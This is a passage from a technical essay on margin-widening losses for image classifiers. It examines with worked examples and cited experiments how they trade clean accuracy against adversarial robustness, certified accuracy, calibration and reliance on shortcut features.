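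Finally, evaluators should run the same attacks on the network with its logits divided by 10, 100 and 1,000. This scaling changes neither the predictions nor the true robust accuracy, so if the measured robust accuracy falls, the lower figure is the better estimate. If it doesn't fall, saturation is unlikely to be the problem, but imbalanced gradients still could be, because dividing both parts of a gradient by the same number leaves their ratio unchanged.

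## What does widening the gap cost in accuracy on ordinary inputs?

Training minimizes the total penalty that the training loss assigns over all the training pictures. If the network can't give every picture the margin that the loss requires, it may reach the lowest total by getting some pictures wrong.

Suppose a network outputs one number, f(x), the cat logit minus the dog logit, which can change by at most 1 per unit of distance between pictures. Nine very similar photographs of dogs lie at one point, and an ambiguous photograph of a cat lies 1 unit away. With a hinge loss and a required margin of 0.4, the network can reduce the loss to zero by outputting −0.5 for the dogs and +0.5 for the cat. With a required margin of 2, it can't reduce the loss to zero.

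| Solution | Output for dogs | Output for cat | Loss on nine dogs | Loss on cat | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every picture right | −0.9 | 0.1 | 9.9 | 1.9 | 11.8 |
| Cat misclassified | −2 | −1 | 0 | 3 | 3 |

The same network can represent either solution, but a larger required margin makes the loss from misclassifying the cat much lower relative to classifying it correctly. In this example, the lowest-loss solution gets the cat wrong whenever the required margin exceeds 1, the distance between the cat and the dogs.

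### One number that trades accuracy for margin

Networks with a limited Lipschitz constant are the cleanest test of this cost, because they can't enlarge their margins simply by scaling up the logits. Béthune, Boissin and colleagues (2021), in *Pay attention to your loss*, argue that the limit itself need not reduce accuracy. Dividing a network's outputs by its Lipschitz constant gives a network with L = 1 that makes exactly the same predictions. They also trained a network with L = 1 to 99.96% accuracy on CIFAR-100 pictures with random labels, so such networks can learn very complicated boundaries. They attribute the poor accuracy that others had reported partly to the loss, which for two classes is

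loss = log [ 1 + exp(−τ·m) ]

where m is the margin, equal to f(x) for a cat and −f(x) for a dog. They call τ the temperature, but it multiplies the margin, whereas the temperature t in the earlier formulas divides the logits. A small τ therefore corresponds to a high t.

When τ is close to zero, the loss is approximately log 2 − τm/2, which is linear in the margin m. Minimising it maximises the average margin, so raising the margin on an easy picture makes up for lowering it by the same amount on a hard one. The resulting classifier has the highest average certified radius, if the radius of a wrong prediction counts as negative. But Béthune and colleagues prove that it can misclassify almost half of the pictures even when the two classes do not overlap.

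When τ is very large, a correct prediction adds almost nothing to the loss, while a wrong one adds about τ times the size of its negative margin. So if some allowed classifier gets every training picture right, training favours one that makes no errors. For each such classifier, the picture with the smallest margin contributes most of the loss, so training maximises the minimum margin.

An example with six photographs on a line shows both extremes. Two cats are at position 0, a dog is at 1, another cat is at 2 and two dogs are at 3. The output again changes by at most 1 per unit of distance. The table gives the solution with the lowest loss for each τ.

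| τ | Margin of the four outer pictures | Margin of the two middle pictures | Average margin | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 1.50 | −0.50 | 0.83 | 67% |
| 1 | 1.06 | −0.06 | 0.69 | 67% |
| 4 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.53 | 100% |
| Very large | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 100% |

The network starts classifying the two middle pictures correctly when τ passes log 3, or about 1.1. Most software uses τ = 1 by default, so the network gets both wrong.

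Béthune and colleagues trained small convolutional networks, with 0.4 million parameters, on CIFAR-10 using cross-entropy, the hinge loss, and the hinge loss combined with a linear reward for the margin. For each loss, settings that gave higher robust accuracy gave lower clean accuracy. With well-chosen settings, a small network reached 88.2% accuracy on held-out images.

They also varied the number of training pictures from 2% to 100% of CIFAR-10. With a large τ, the network needed more pictures before its accuracy on new ones approached its training accuracy. With a small τ, the two were close but stopped improving at a low level. A large τ therefore doesn't guarantee high accuracy on new pictures when data are scarce.

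Multiplying the logits by τ has the same effect on the loss as allowing a Lipschitz constant L that is τ times as large. Chiron, Mamalet and colleagues (2026) therefore varied L directly in *LiST*. They trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10, keeping the design and cross-entropy loss the same. The attacks had an ℓ2 budget of 0.5.

| Lipschitz constant L | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Certified accuracy at 36/255 |
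|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63.1% | 47.5% | 55.9% |
| 4 | 78.2% | 51.8% | 62.1% |
| 16 | 85.5% | 46.1% | 47.2% |
| 32 | 86.7% | 41.9% | 30.8% |
| 128 | 88.6% | 32.8% | 0.8% |

From L = 4 upwards, each gain in clean accuracy comes with a loss of robustness. But the network with L = 1 is worse than the one with L = 4 on all three measures. A larger share of its correct predictions are certified (89% against 79%), but it makes far fewer correct predictions, so fewer are certified in total. Emphasising the margin too strongly can therefore reduce robust accuracy as well as clean accuracy, at least at these budgets.

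An ordinary ResNet-18 had 93.0% clean accuracy in the same comparison, higher than any of the constrained networks. An adversarially trained ResNet-18 had 87.0% clean accuracy and 61.9% accuracy under AutoAttack, but no certificates.

### Published networks at different points of the trade-off

Lai and colleagues list results for many certified networks on CIFAR-10. AOL Large (2022) and SLL X-Large (2023) have high certified accuracy at large radii but low clean accuracy. BRONet-L, the larger of Lai and colleagues' own networks, appears here without their logit annealing loss.

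| Network | Parameters | Clean accuracy | Certified at 36/255 | Certified at 72/255 | Certified at 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AOL Large | 136 million | 71.6% | 64.0% | 56.4% | 49.0% |
| SLL X-Large | 236 million | 73.3% | 64.8% | 55.7% | 47.1% |
| BRONet-L | 68 million | 81.0% | 70.2% | 57.1% | 43.0% |

BRONet-L has 9.4 points more clean accuracy than AOL Large but 6.0 points less certified accuracy at a radius of 108/255, so which network is better depends on the radius. The same happens on CIFAR-100, where BRONet-L has higher clean accuracy (53.6% versus 43.7%) but lower certified accuracy at 108/255 (19.2% versus 20.7%).

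The loss does not explain the whole difference, because the networks also differ in their layers and size. For example, BRONet's main layers preserve the length of every vector, while AOL's can shrink it. Comparisons within one network are more informative, and they show much smaller drops in accuracy. Switching the ten-layer network from cross-entropy to logit annealing lowered clean accuracy by at most 0.6 points.

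Varying the annealing strength β tests more directly whether continued training on easy pictures lowers accuracy, because a higher β makes the loss stop widening large margins sooner. On CIFAR-100, raising β from 1 to 7 increased clean accuracy from 48.6% to 49.0% and reduced certified accuracy at 108/255 from 17.2% to 16.1%. The increase in clean accuracy fits the explanation, but at 0.4 points it could easily be chance.

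Lai and colleagues also warn that certificate regularisation, the unbounded reward for the margin, tends to lower clean accuracy as it enlarges margins, but their results show little sign of this at the strength they used. Adding the reward to cross-entropy changed the ten-layer network's clean accuracy from 48.5% to 48.4% on CIFAR-100 and from 38.0% to 38.5% on Tiny-ImageNet. Certified accuracy at 108/255 rose from 14.4% to 15.4% on CIFAR-100 and from 10.3% to 11.7% on Tiny-ImageNet.

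### The smallest margin and the average margin

Ordinary networks have no fixed limit on L, but they may have a similar trade-off. In *Understanding Adversarial Robustness*, Wu and Yu compare the minimum and average input margins over a set of pictures, counting a margin as negative when the prediction is wrong. In the six-picture example, increasing τ from small to very large raises the minimum from −0.5 to 0.5 but lowers the average from 0.83 to 0.50. Wu and Yu found that ordinary training changes the two margins in the same directions as in the example.

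Wu and Yu first trained a linear classifier to tell zeros from ones in MNIST. These digits are separable, so Soudry and colleagues' theorem predicts that the minimum margin will approach that of a support vector machine. It did, but the average margin fell sharply during the first few passes through the data and then kept falling. The same pattern appeared in linear classifiers and neural networks trained on all ten classes of MNIST and CIFAR-10. For the neural networks, Wu and Yu estimated the margins from gradients at randomly chosen points around each picture.

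The two margins do not always conflict, since the same boundary can maximise both in a highly symmetric dataset. When they do conflict, ordinary training seems to move the boundary away from the few pictures closest to it and closer to most of the others.

To raise the average gap between the top two scores, Wu and Yu added a reward for that gap, capped so that a few very large gaps could not dominate. They also added a penalty that pushes each layer's weights towards orthogonality, which limits how fast the outputs can change. The table compares ordinary training, the penalty alone, and the reward and penalty together on CIFAR-10. The attack was projected gradient descent with an ℓ2 limit on the perturbation.

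| Network and training | Clean accuracy | Attacked, ε = 0.2 | Attacked, ε = 0.4 | Average input margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One hidden layer, ordinary | 54.0% | 26.7% | 10.0% | 0.17 |
| One hidden layer, penalty | 50.1% | 41.7% | 32.6% | 0.45 |
| One hidden layer, penalty and margin reward | 50.4% | 42.8% | 35.7% | 0.54 |
| Convolutional, ordinary | 78.8% | 39.8% | 36.3% | 0.09 |
| Convolutional, penalty | 80.5% | 58.7% | 32.5% | 0.26 |
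| Convolutional, penalty and margin reward | 78.1% | 59.8% | 38.7% | 0.31 |

In the network with one hidden layer, the penalty accounted for the whole drop in accuracy, and the margin reward recovered a little of it. In the convolutional network, the penalty raised clean accuracy by 1.8 points and the reward then lowered it by 2.4 points. The effect on accuracy therefore depends on the network as well as the training loss.

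The convolutional networks' accuracies under attack are doubtful. Doubling the attack budget from 0.2 to 0.4 lowered the ordinary network's accuracy by only 3.5 points, which suggests the attack was getting stuck. On MNIST, an ordinary convolutional network appeared to keep 87.5% accuracy at a budget of 2.0, compared with only 27.0% for the one with the penalty. The ordinary network's higher accuracy is more likely due to gradient masking than to real robustness.

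### What happens to the probabilities

A wider gap also makes a network's predictions more confident. With two classes, a gap of 1 gives the leading class a probability of 73%, and a gap of 3 gives it 95%. A classifier is calibrated if these probabilities match how often it is right, so about 80% of its predictions with 80% confidence are correct. The usual measure, expected calibration error, groups predictions by confidence and averages the difference between confidence and accuracy over the groups. If 100 predictions have a confidence of 90% and 75 of them are correct, that group has an error of 15 points.

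If a loss widens the gaps without making the network more accurate, the network becomes overconfident, unless it was underconfident before. The standard fix is temperature scaling, which divides all the logits by a constant T chosen on held-out images. Since this changes neither the predictions nor the certified radii, poor calibration is much easier to correct than lost accuracy.

A tight Lipschitz limit can make a network underconfident. If two pictures of different classes are 1.0 apart and equally share the margin that L = 1 allows, even a two-class network can be at most 67% confident in each prediction, however reliable it is. In Chiron and colleagues' experiment, the network with L = 1 was underconfident by 23.0 points on average, while those with L = 32 and L = 128 were overconfident by 1.5 and 5.5 points.

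Their method, LiST, searches for the L at which the network is calibrated. After each pass through the training data, it finds the best T on a held-out tenth of the pictures and divides L by T. This tightens the limit for an overconfident network, whose T is above 1, and loosens it for an underconfident one. On CIFAR-10, L settled at about 35 whether it started at 0.01 or at 10. The calibrated L was lower with fewer training pictures, falling to 5.2 with 1,000.

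LiST also works with an offset in the loss. Raising the offset from 0 to 3 lowered clean accuracy from 86.6% to 76.9% and raised certified accuracy at 36/255 from 34.5% to 63.1%. The 34.5% figure is uncertain, because the paper also gives 25.8% for what appears to be the same setting. Calibration error stayed low, at 0.8 and 1.2 points. This is probably because the offset makes the network more confident and LiST then tightens L, which increases the certified radius for a given gap.

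The network with a fixed L of 4 and no offset had similar clean and certified accuracy, 78.2% and 62.1%, but a calibration error of 13.5 points. The offset therefore did little to improve the trade-off between accuracy and robustness. Instead, LiST adds good calibration at whatever point of the trade-off the user chooses. Temperature scaling after training might have achieved much the same, but the comparison did not include it.

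### Where accuracy held or rose

Clean accuracy falls most when L is tightly limited and the task is difficult. In *LipSSD*, Lébé, Prudent and colleagues (2026) found both large losses and almost none with the same method. They limited the Lipschitz constants of most layers in an object detector, a network that finds and labels the objects in a picture. They tested a tighter and a looser version on Pascal VOC (20 kinds of everyday objects), KITTI (cars, cyclists and pedestrians) and LARD (airport runways).

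The scores below run from 0 to 100 and rise when the detector finds more objects, labels them correctly and places its boxes accurately. The attack targeted the positions of the boxes, with an ℓ2 budget of 3 on Pascal VOC and 1 on the other datasets.

| Data | Ordinary: clean, attacked | Looser limit: clean, attacked | Tighter limit: clean, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pascal VOC | 78.7, 2.6 | 65.1, 16.4 | 56.6, 33.2 |
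| KITTI | 79.8, 27.5 | 80.0, 63.8 | 76.8, 70.4 |
| LARD | 95.1, 1.6 | 95.4, 15.4 | 94.8, 20.3 |

On KITTI and LARD, the looser limit did not lower scores on clean images. On Pascal VOC, it lowered the clean score by 13.6 points, and the tighter limit lowered it by 22.1. The difficulty of the task is probably only part of the reason, since the constrained layers also prevented Lébé and colleagues from starting with pretrained weights. When they varied τ in the classification part of the loss on Pascal VOC, lower values gave more robustness and lower clean scores, the same trade-off as in image classification.

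Accuracy can rise when the required margin is modest and nothing limits L. The loss that Khazem calls MaCS is

loss = cross-entropy + 0.1·max(0, 1 − m)² + 0.5·D

where D is the penalty for predictions that change under slight noise or blur. An unconstrained network can reach a margin of 1 on an easy picture without taking margin from a hard one, so the conflict in the cat and dog example need not arise.

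MaCS was more accurate than cross-entropy and three other common training methods in 27 of 38 combinations of dataset and network. With a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100, it raised clean accuracy from 63.4% to 69.2% and cut calibration error from 24.6 to 3.1 points. Temperature scaling removes most of the calibration advantage, leaving errors of 3.4 points for cross-entropy and 2.7 for MaCS.

Average accuracy on corrupted CIFAR-100 pictures rose from 20.0% to 24.6%. The test used 19 kinds of corruption, including the noise and blur that the network had seen in training, at five strengths. In a separate CIFAR-10 breakdown without noise and blur, accuracy rose by only 1.1 points, from 49.9% to 51.0%.

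Khazem also tested the two added terms separately, using a different network, ConvNeXt-Tiny, on CIFAR-100.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 75.5% | 19.3 points |
| With margin term | 75.9% | 16.5 points |
| With consistency term | 76.2% | 14.3 points |
| With both | 77.7% | 12.6 points |

The margin term alone added less than half a point of accuracy, which is within the variation between runs that Khazem reports for ResNet-50. Adding it to the consistency term raised accuracy by a further 1.4 points. These results therefore don't show that the wider gap caused most of the improvement in ResNet-50's accuracy.

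It is less obvious why the margin term should improve calibration, since it never narrows the gap on a correctly classified picture. The squared hinge may help by penalising confident mistakes. At a margin of 0.5, it adds 0.1 to the size of the gradient on the correct logit, but at a margin of −5 it adds 1.2, more than cross-entropy can contribute. Khazem's margin measurements don't settle the question. Khazem reports that MaCS raised the average logit margin from 2.31 to 3.64 on ResNet-50, and gives the same two numbers for ConvNeXt-Tiny, so at least one pair is probably a mistake.

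## Can a preference for large margins favour fragile features?

Two classifiers can both get every clean input right, one by using a robust feature and the other by adding up many faint, non-robust ones, so you cannot tell from clean accuracy which features a classifier relies on. A small linear example shows how maximising the margin can favour the faint features.

Suppose each input x is a list of 101 numbers and its label y is +1 or −1. The first number, the strong feature, equals y. The other 100, the weak features, each equal 0.2y. A linear classifier with weights w predicts the sign of w·x, so any classifier with positive weights gets every input right.

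The ℓ2 distance from an input to the boundary is y(w·x)/‖w‖₂. This distance is largest when the weights are proportional to the features' strengths, for example 1 on the strong feature and 0.2 on each of the 100 weak ones. The output is then 1 + 100 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 5 in size and the weight vector has length √(1 + 100 × 0.04) ≈ 2.236, so the distance is 5/2.236 ≈ 2.236. A classifier that uses only the strong feature has a distance of 1.

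An ℓ∞ attacker can shift all 101 numbers at once, and a shift of ε in each lowers the output by up to ε times the sum of the absolute weights. That sum is 1 + 100 × 0.2 = 21, so the maximum-margin classifier's prediction flips at ε = 5/21, or about 0.238. At that point the strong feature has fallen from 1 to 0.762, but each weak feature has gone from 0.2 to −0.038, and their combined contribution to the output cancels the strong feature's. The classifier that uses only the strong feature doesn't flip until ε reaches 1.

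| Weights (strong, each weak) | ℓ2 distance | ℓ∞ distance |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 0.2 (maximum ℓ2 margin) | 2.236 | 0.238 |
| 1, 0 (strong feature alone) | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 (equal weights) | 2.090 | 0.208 |

Under ℓ2 attacks, however, the strong feature is easier to reverse than all the weak ones together. Reversing the strong feature takes a distance of just over 1, while reversing all the weak ones takes just over √(100 × 0.04) = 2. Whether a large margin favours fragile features therefore depends on the norm used to limit the attack.

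The optimiser matters for the same reason. *Bridging the Gap Between Adversarial Robustness and Optimization Bias* (Faghri, Gowal and Vasconcelos, 2021) shows that, for linear models, the type of optimiser is directly related to the attack that the trained model resists. Gradient descent favours the weights in the first row of the table. The equal weights in the last row maximise the margin when the size of a set of weights is measured by its largest weight, which is the measure that Fan et al. derived for Adam. These equal weights do best against an attacker with a limit on the sum of all the changes, but slightly worse than gradient descent's solution against an ℓ∞ attacker.

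Every input here is the same vector multiplied by its label, so the gradient of any loss on the margin points along (1, 0.2, …, 0.2). Starting from zero weights, gradient descent therefore reaches the same direction with cross-entropy, the hinge or an unbounded reward for the margin. In this example, a gap-widening loss neither causes nor worsens the reliance on weak features, which comes from the optimiser's bias towards short weight vectors.

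### When the widest margin uses a shortcut

Weak features in this example predict the label perfectly. A shortcut does so only most of the time, and the relationship may reverse outside the training data. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, ask why a classifier would use a shortcut when another feature already determines the label. Their inputs have the form

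x = (B·z, y, δ)

where y is the label, z is a shortcut that equals y with probability ρ and −y otherwise, and δ is a long list of random noise. The factor B, which is greater than 1, makes the shortcut larger than the stable feature y.

They prove that the maximum-margin classifier can depend more on the shortcut than on the stable feature. Let n be the number of training examples, k the number in which the shortcut is misleading, and d the number of values in each input. The result holds with probability at least 1 − 1/(3n) if n is large enough, k is below n/10, d is at least a constant times k·log(3n), and B exceeds a constant times √(d/k). Then

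B·w_z > w_y

where w_z and w_y are the weights on the shortcut and the stable feature.

The proof compares the lengths of weight vectors because the maximum-margin classifier has the shortest weight vector that gives every training example a margin of at least 1. Suppose B is 100, the shortcut misleads in 10 of 1,000 examples, and each input has 3,000 noise values. The stable feature needs a weight of 1 to give every example a margin of 1. The shortcut needs a weight of only 0.01 to give 990 examples that margin, but it gives the other ten a margin of −1.

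The classifier can get those ten right by memorising their noise. Its noise weights can be a small multiple of the sum of the ten noise vectors, each multiplied by its label. This adds about 3,000 times the multiple to the margin of each of the ten examples, because the sum includes that example's own noise. Other examples match the sum only by chance, which typically changes their margins by √(10 × 3,000), or about 173, times the multiple. A multiple of 2/3,000 therefore raises the ten margins from −1 to about 1 and changes the others much less.

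The squared weights are 0.0001 for the shortcut and about 0.013 for the noise, compared with 1 for the stable feature. Correcting for the chance matches requires somewhat larger weights, but the total stays far below 1. The shortest solution therefore relies mostly on the shortcut and on memorised noise. The memorised noise is useless on new examples, so the classifier correctly labels at most half of those with a misleading shortcut. Puli and colleagues show that this can happen even when the model has fewer parameters than training examples.

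Their simulation trained a linear classifier on 1,000 examples of 300 values each, with B = 10 and a shortcut that was right 90% of the time. On test data where the shortcut was right only 10% of the time, accuracy stayed below 40%, even after 50,000 passes through the training data. But this run may not show the maximum-margin solution. The shortcut was wrong in about 100 training examples, so k·log(3n) is about 800, well above d = 300. The theorem therefore applies only if its unspecified constant is below about 0.37. By the rough calculation above, memorising 100 examples would also take more squared weight than using the stable feature. The classifier may have relied on the shortcut partly because training learns larger-scale features faster.

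A shortcut also need not be fragile. With B = 10, an attacker must change the shortcut by more than 10 to reverse it, but the stable feature by only slightly more than 1. Likewise, the water behind a bird can be a misleading clue to its species, but changing each colour value by 8/255 would not turn the water into a forest. The theorem concerns a change in the data and does not consider attacks.

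The memorised noise, however, has the same weakness as the first example. In the case with ten misleading examples, the absolute values of the 3,000 noise weights add up to about 5. An ℓ∞ change of about 0.2 would therefore reduce a margin of 1 to zero, whereas a classifier that used only the stable feature would withstand a change of up to 1. Under ℓ2 attacks, the memorising classifier would again be safer.

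### Equal margins instead of large ones

Puli and colleagues propose giving every example the same margin. A classifier that uses the shortcut has larger margins on examples where the shortcut predicts the correct label than on those where it predicts the wrong one, so making the margins more equal should reduce the shortcut's influence.

For their linear data, they prove that if every training example has exactly the same margin b, and there are more examples than input values, the weights must be (0, b, 0, …, 0). The classifier then uses only the stable feature. These weights give every example margin b because the stable feature always equals the label. Any other solution would differ from them by a vector whose dot product with every training example is zero. Random noise spreads the examples in all directions, so only the zero vector has this property.

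The proof fails when there are more parameters than training examples, as in most deep networks, because many different solutions give equal margins. It also doesn't help with the first example, where every classifier gives all inputs the same margin, whether it uses the strong feature, the weak ones or both.

To encourage equal margins, Puli and colleagues use losses that fall up to a target margin and then rise again. One of them, for two classes with margin m and target u, is

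loss = log[1 + exp(−m)] if m ≤ u, and log[1 + exp(m − 2u)] if m > u

With a target of 2, the loss is 0.127 at a margin of 2 and 0.313 at margins of both 1 and 3. It pulls a margin of 10 back towards 2, whereas a hinge loss would leave that margin unchanged. Another version is cross-entropy plus a penalty on the squared logit. The penalty comes from *Gradient Starvation* (2020), which argues that once a network has learned a strong feature, the gradient becomes too small for the network to learn weaker ones well.

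Puli and colleagues tested these losses on three datasets with known shortcuts. In CelebA, the task is to recognise blond hair and the shortcut is the person's gender. In Waterbirds, the task is to tell water birds from land birds and the shortcut is the background, which usually matches the type of bird. In CivilComments, the task is to classify online comments as toxic or not and the shortcut is whether they mention particular demographic groups. The table gives accuracy on the worst-performing group in each dataset, such as blond men in CelebA. Just Train Twice is an existing method that trains one network to find difficult examples, then trains a second with more weight on those examples.

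| Training | CelebA | Waterbirds | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Settings chosen using group labels* | | | |
| Cross-entropy | 72.8% | 70.8% | 60.1% |
| Loss that rises above the target | 81.1% | 75.9% | 67.8% |
| Logit penalty | 81.4% | 80.5% | 69.9% |
| Just Train Twice | 75.2% | 71.7% | 69.9% |
| *Settings chosen without group labels* | | | |
| Cross-entropy | 57.5% | 69.1% | 60.7% |
| Loss that rises above the target | 76.7% | 74.5% | 66.0% |
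| Logit penalty | 70.3% | 78.7% | 67.8% |
| Just Train Twice | 53.3% | 71.7% | 53.4% |

Margin control beat cross-entropy in every comparison, which is good evidence that it can reduce reliance on shortcuts in deep networks. The size of the improvement is less certain because each figure is the average of only two runs, and cross-entropy's 72.8% on CelebA has a standard deviation of 9.4 points. Changing the learning rate and weight decay also moved the cross-entropy result on CelebA by more than 20 points. Puli and colleagues suggest that large values of these settings prevent the margins from growing, which would have much the same effect as margin control.

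A network trained with the logit penalty can still use the shortcut. *Gradient Starvation* tested the penalty on handwritten digits whose colour usually matched the label in training but mostly contradicted it in the test. Test accuracy was 23.7% with cross-entropy, and the penalty raised it to 68.4%. When the digits were removed and only the misleading colour remained, both networks scored 9.4%, so both had learned to follow the colour. But the penalised network was less confident in its predictions from colour, which allowed the digit's shape to outweigh the colour when both were present.

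*Gradient Starvation* also reports one of the few tests of margin control under attack. Under projected gradient descent attacks with a budget of 0.05, the penalty raised a CIFAR-10 network's accuracy from 30.1% to 67.7%, while clean accuracy stayed at about 93%. On CIFAR-100, accuracy under attack rose from 14.3% to 24.9%.

These gains are weak evidence of robustness. If the attack budget is measured in ℓ∞, it is larger than 8/255, which is usually enough to reduce an ordinary CIFAR-10 network's accuracy to zero, so an attack that leaves 30% accuracy is probably too weak. If the budget is measured in ℓ2, it is very small. As with logit squeezing, the penalty may have hindered the attack without making the network robust, and only a stronger attack could rule that out.

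### Shortcuts that survive margin control

Lim, Kim and Moon (2026) argue in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* that large margins are not the only reason for shortcut learning. They use the neural tangent kernel (NTK), which measures how much a training step on one input changes the network's output on another. The kernel splits what a network learns into separate patterns, called eigenfunctions, and each pattern's eigenvalue determines how fast the network learns it.

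Their data form clusters, such as water birds over water and water birds over land. They show that, in a linear network, patterns that match large clusters have larger eigenvalues when the cluster centres have similar lengths. A shortcut is right for most of the training data, so its clusters are large and the network learns it early.

The shortcut also keeps its influence at the end of training. If the cluster centres are perpendicular to each other and the network minimises squared error, the size of its weight in the direction of cluster k is

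|w_k| = π_k‖μ_k‖ / (V + π_k‖μ_k‖²)

where π_k is the cluster's share of the data, μ_k is its centre, and V is the average variance within clusters. Suppose there are two classes, each with a large cluster holding 45% of the data and a small one holding 5%, and all four centres have length 1. If V is 0.05, the weights are 0.45/0.50 = 0.90 for the large clusters and 0.05/0.10 = 0.50 for the small ones. The classifier then gets about 0.3% of the large clusters wrong and 6% of the small ones. Equal weights would get 1.3% of each wrong.

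If V were 0.0005 instead, the weights would be 0.999 and 0.990, and the size of the clusters would hardly matter. The shortcut persists because, when the features are noisy, relying more on the patterns of the large clusters lowers the error on the training data as a whole, even though it raises the error on the small clusters.

Lim and colleagues then consider what happens when the logit penalty becomes very strong. The outputs shrink towards zero, where the cross-entropy of an output f is close to log 2 − yf/2. Adding a penalty of (λ/2)f² gives, apart from a constant,

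(λ/2)·[f − y/(2λ)]²

which is the squared error for a target of ±1/(2λ) instead of ±1. A smaller target shrinks all the weights by the same factor, so the decision boundary is the one that ordinary squared error would give. The shortcut's influence therefore survives even though the penalty keeps every margin tiny.

This is consistent with the theorem of Puli and colleagues. Their stable feature equals the label exactly, so a classifier can give every example the same margin, and training with squared error would also find that solution. In the data of Lim and colleagues, every feature varies within its cluster, so a linear classifier cannot give all examples the same margin. Real photographs are surely closer to this second case, since no measurable pattern takes exactly the same value in every picture of a bird.

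The reply shows that margin control does not always remove a shortcut, but it does not show that margin control is unhelpful. Its theorem concerns linear networks and an infinitely strong penalty, whereas Puli and colleagues tuned the strength and improved worst-group accuracy on all three datasets. In a small nonlinear network trained on four clusters, Lim and colleagues found that a penalty strength of 1 already gave about the same boundary as squared error. In a pretrained ResNet-18 on both Waterbirds and CelebA, labels based on shortcuts matched the fast-learned patterns better than the true labels did. However, Lim and colleagues chose those shortcut labels by inspecting the network's predictions, so some agreement was to be expected.

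### Robust features merged into a fragile one

In a nonlinear network, even features that are robust by themselves can produce a fragile classifier. The first sign of this came from theorems about ReLU networks with two layers. When such a network already classifies its training data correctly, gradient flow (gradient descent with infinitely small steps) on cross-entropy leads towards a solution of

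minimise ½‖θ‖² subject to a margin of at least 1 on every training example

or at least towards a point that meets the first-order conditions for a solution. Here θ contains all the network's parameters. The problem limits the size of the parameters and does not mention distances between inputs.

*Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* (2022) shows that when the training inputs are nearly perpendicular, every two-layer network that meets those conditions is vulnerable to very small ℓ2 changes to its input. Yet other two-layer networks classify the same data correctly and resist changes of order √d, where d is the number of input values. A single perturbation also works against every network that gradient flow might reach.

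In *Feature Averaging*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) study what such a network learns from data that form k clusters with perpendicular centres of length √d, where each class contains several clusters. They prove that gradient descent from small random weights makes every neuron for a class respond to the average of that class's cluster centres, whereas a robust network would give each cluster its own neurons. The trained network classifies clean inputs almost perfectly, but an ℓ2 change of order √(d/k) is enough to flip its predictions on nearly all of them.

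One simulation used ten clusters, five in each class, and inputs of 3,072 values. For an input at the centre of a positive cluster, an attacker can bring the output to zero most efficiently by subtracting a tenth of each positive centre and adding a tenth of each negative one. Because the centres are perpendicular, the total change has length 0.1 × √10 × √3,072, or 17.5. The nearest negative centre is 78.4 away, so a boundary halfway between them would be 39.2 away. The averaged network's boundary is less than half as far away because the attacker can exploit all ten directions at once.

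A preference for small parameters would favour this merging. In the simulation, each class had five neurons with fixed output weights. If all five respond to the sum of the class's centres, they can produce the same outputs as five separate detectors with only a fifth of the squared weight. This suggests why large margins and feature averaging occur together, although the proof by Li, Pan and colleagues follows the steps of training and does not use the margin.

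More detailed labels solve the problem in their setting. When the network learns to predict the cluster and not just the class, gradient descent gives each cluster its own neurons, and the resulting classifier resists changes of order √d. Li, Pan and colleagues also trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 to separate five of the classes from the other five. Networks trained on all ten labels were more robust to projected gradient descent than those trained only on the two groups, even when tested on telling the groups apart. This result agrees with the theory but does not prove that averaging caused the difference, and they did not test the networks with AutoAttack.

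All these networks used cross-entropy or its two-class version, so the results suggest that this kind of fragility may depend more on the labels than on the loss. With only two labels, a gap-widening loss would still not train the network to keep the clusters apart.

### Maximising the margin on attacked inputs

The linear example has a simple remedy, which is to maximise the margin that remains after the attack. For an ℓ∞ budget c, *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes* defines the robust maximum-margin direction as the weight vector of length 1 that maximises

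min over i of [ yᵢ(w·xᵢ) − c‖w‖₁ ]

The term c‖w‖₁ is the most damage the attacker can do. It penalises many small weights more than one large weight of the same ℓ2 length. For example, a single weight of 1 and a set of 100 weights of 0.1 both have an ℓ2 length of 1, but their ℓ1 norms are 1 and 10.

In the example with one strong and 100 weak features, the best weights are proportional to 1 − c for the strong feature and 0.2 − c for each weak one. The weak features' weights are zero once c reaches 0.2.

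| Training budget c | Weak weight divided by strong weight | ℓ2 distance | ℓ∞ distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.200 | 2.24 | 0.24 |
| 0.10 | 0.111 | 2.16 | 0.27 |
| 0.15 | 0.059 | 1.88 | 0.32 |
| 0.19 | 0.012 | 1.24 | 0.56 |
| 0.20 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Training with an attack budget of half the strength of the weak features barely improves the ℓ∞ distance. Most of the gain comes just before the budget reaches 0.2, the point at which the attacker can erase the weak features completely. The ℓ2 distance falls at the same time, so training against ℓ∞ attacks makes the classifier weaker against ℓ2 attacks.

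*Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes* proves that gradient descent on the attacked version of the two-class cross-entropy loss converges to this direction at any constant step size, provided that some linear classifier can withstand every attack within the budget. An earlier proof required extremely small steps. Convergence is slow, with an error that shrinks like ln(ln t)/ln t after t steps. For any budget and any number of steps, there is also a dataset on which the loss is still a fixed amount above its minimum after that many steps.

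An ℓ2 attacker would reduce the margin by c‖w‖₂, which is the same for every weight vector of length 1, so the same direction would give the largest margin on both clean and attacked inputs.

*Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness* (Li and Li, 2024) proves a similar result for a two-layer convolutional network. The images consist of patches, a few with a strong feature and many with a weak one. In one simulation, one patch had the strong feature, with strength 2, and 15 patches had the weak feature, with strength 1. The network's activation function makes early learning depend on the cubes of these strengths, which add up to 8 for the strong feature and 15 for the weak one. Ordinary training therefore learned the weak feature first, and once the loss was low, little gradient was left to learn the strong one.

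Their attacker could change each value by up to 1.2, which was enough to reverse the weak feature but could only reduce the strong one from 2 to 0.8. Under adversarial training, the network also learned the weak feature first, and robust accuracy stayed at zero for about 150 passes through the data. After that, the attacks cancelled any further benefit from the weak feature, and the network began to learn the strong one. Li and Li prove that both solutions can bring the ordinary training loss close to zero, so the order in which the network learns the features determines which solution it reaches.

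### From maximum-margin theorems to gap-widening losses

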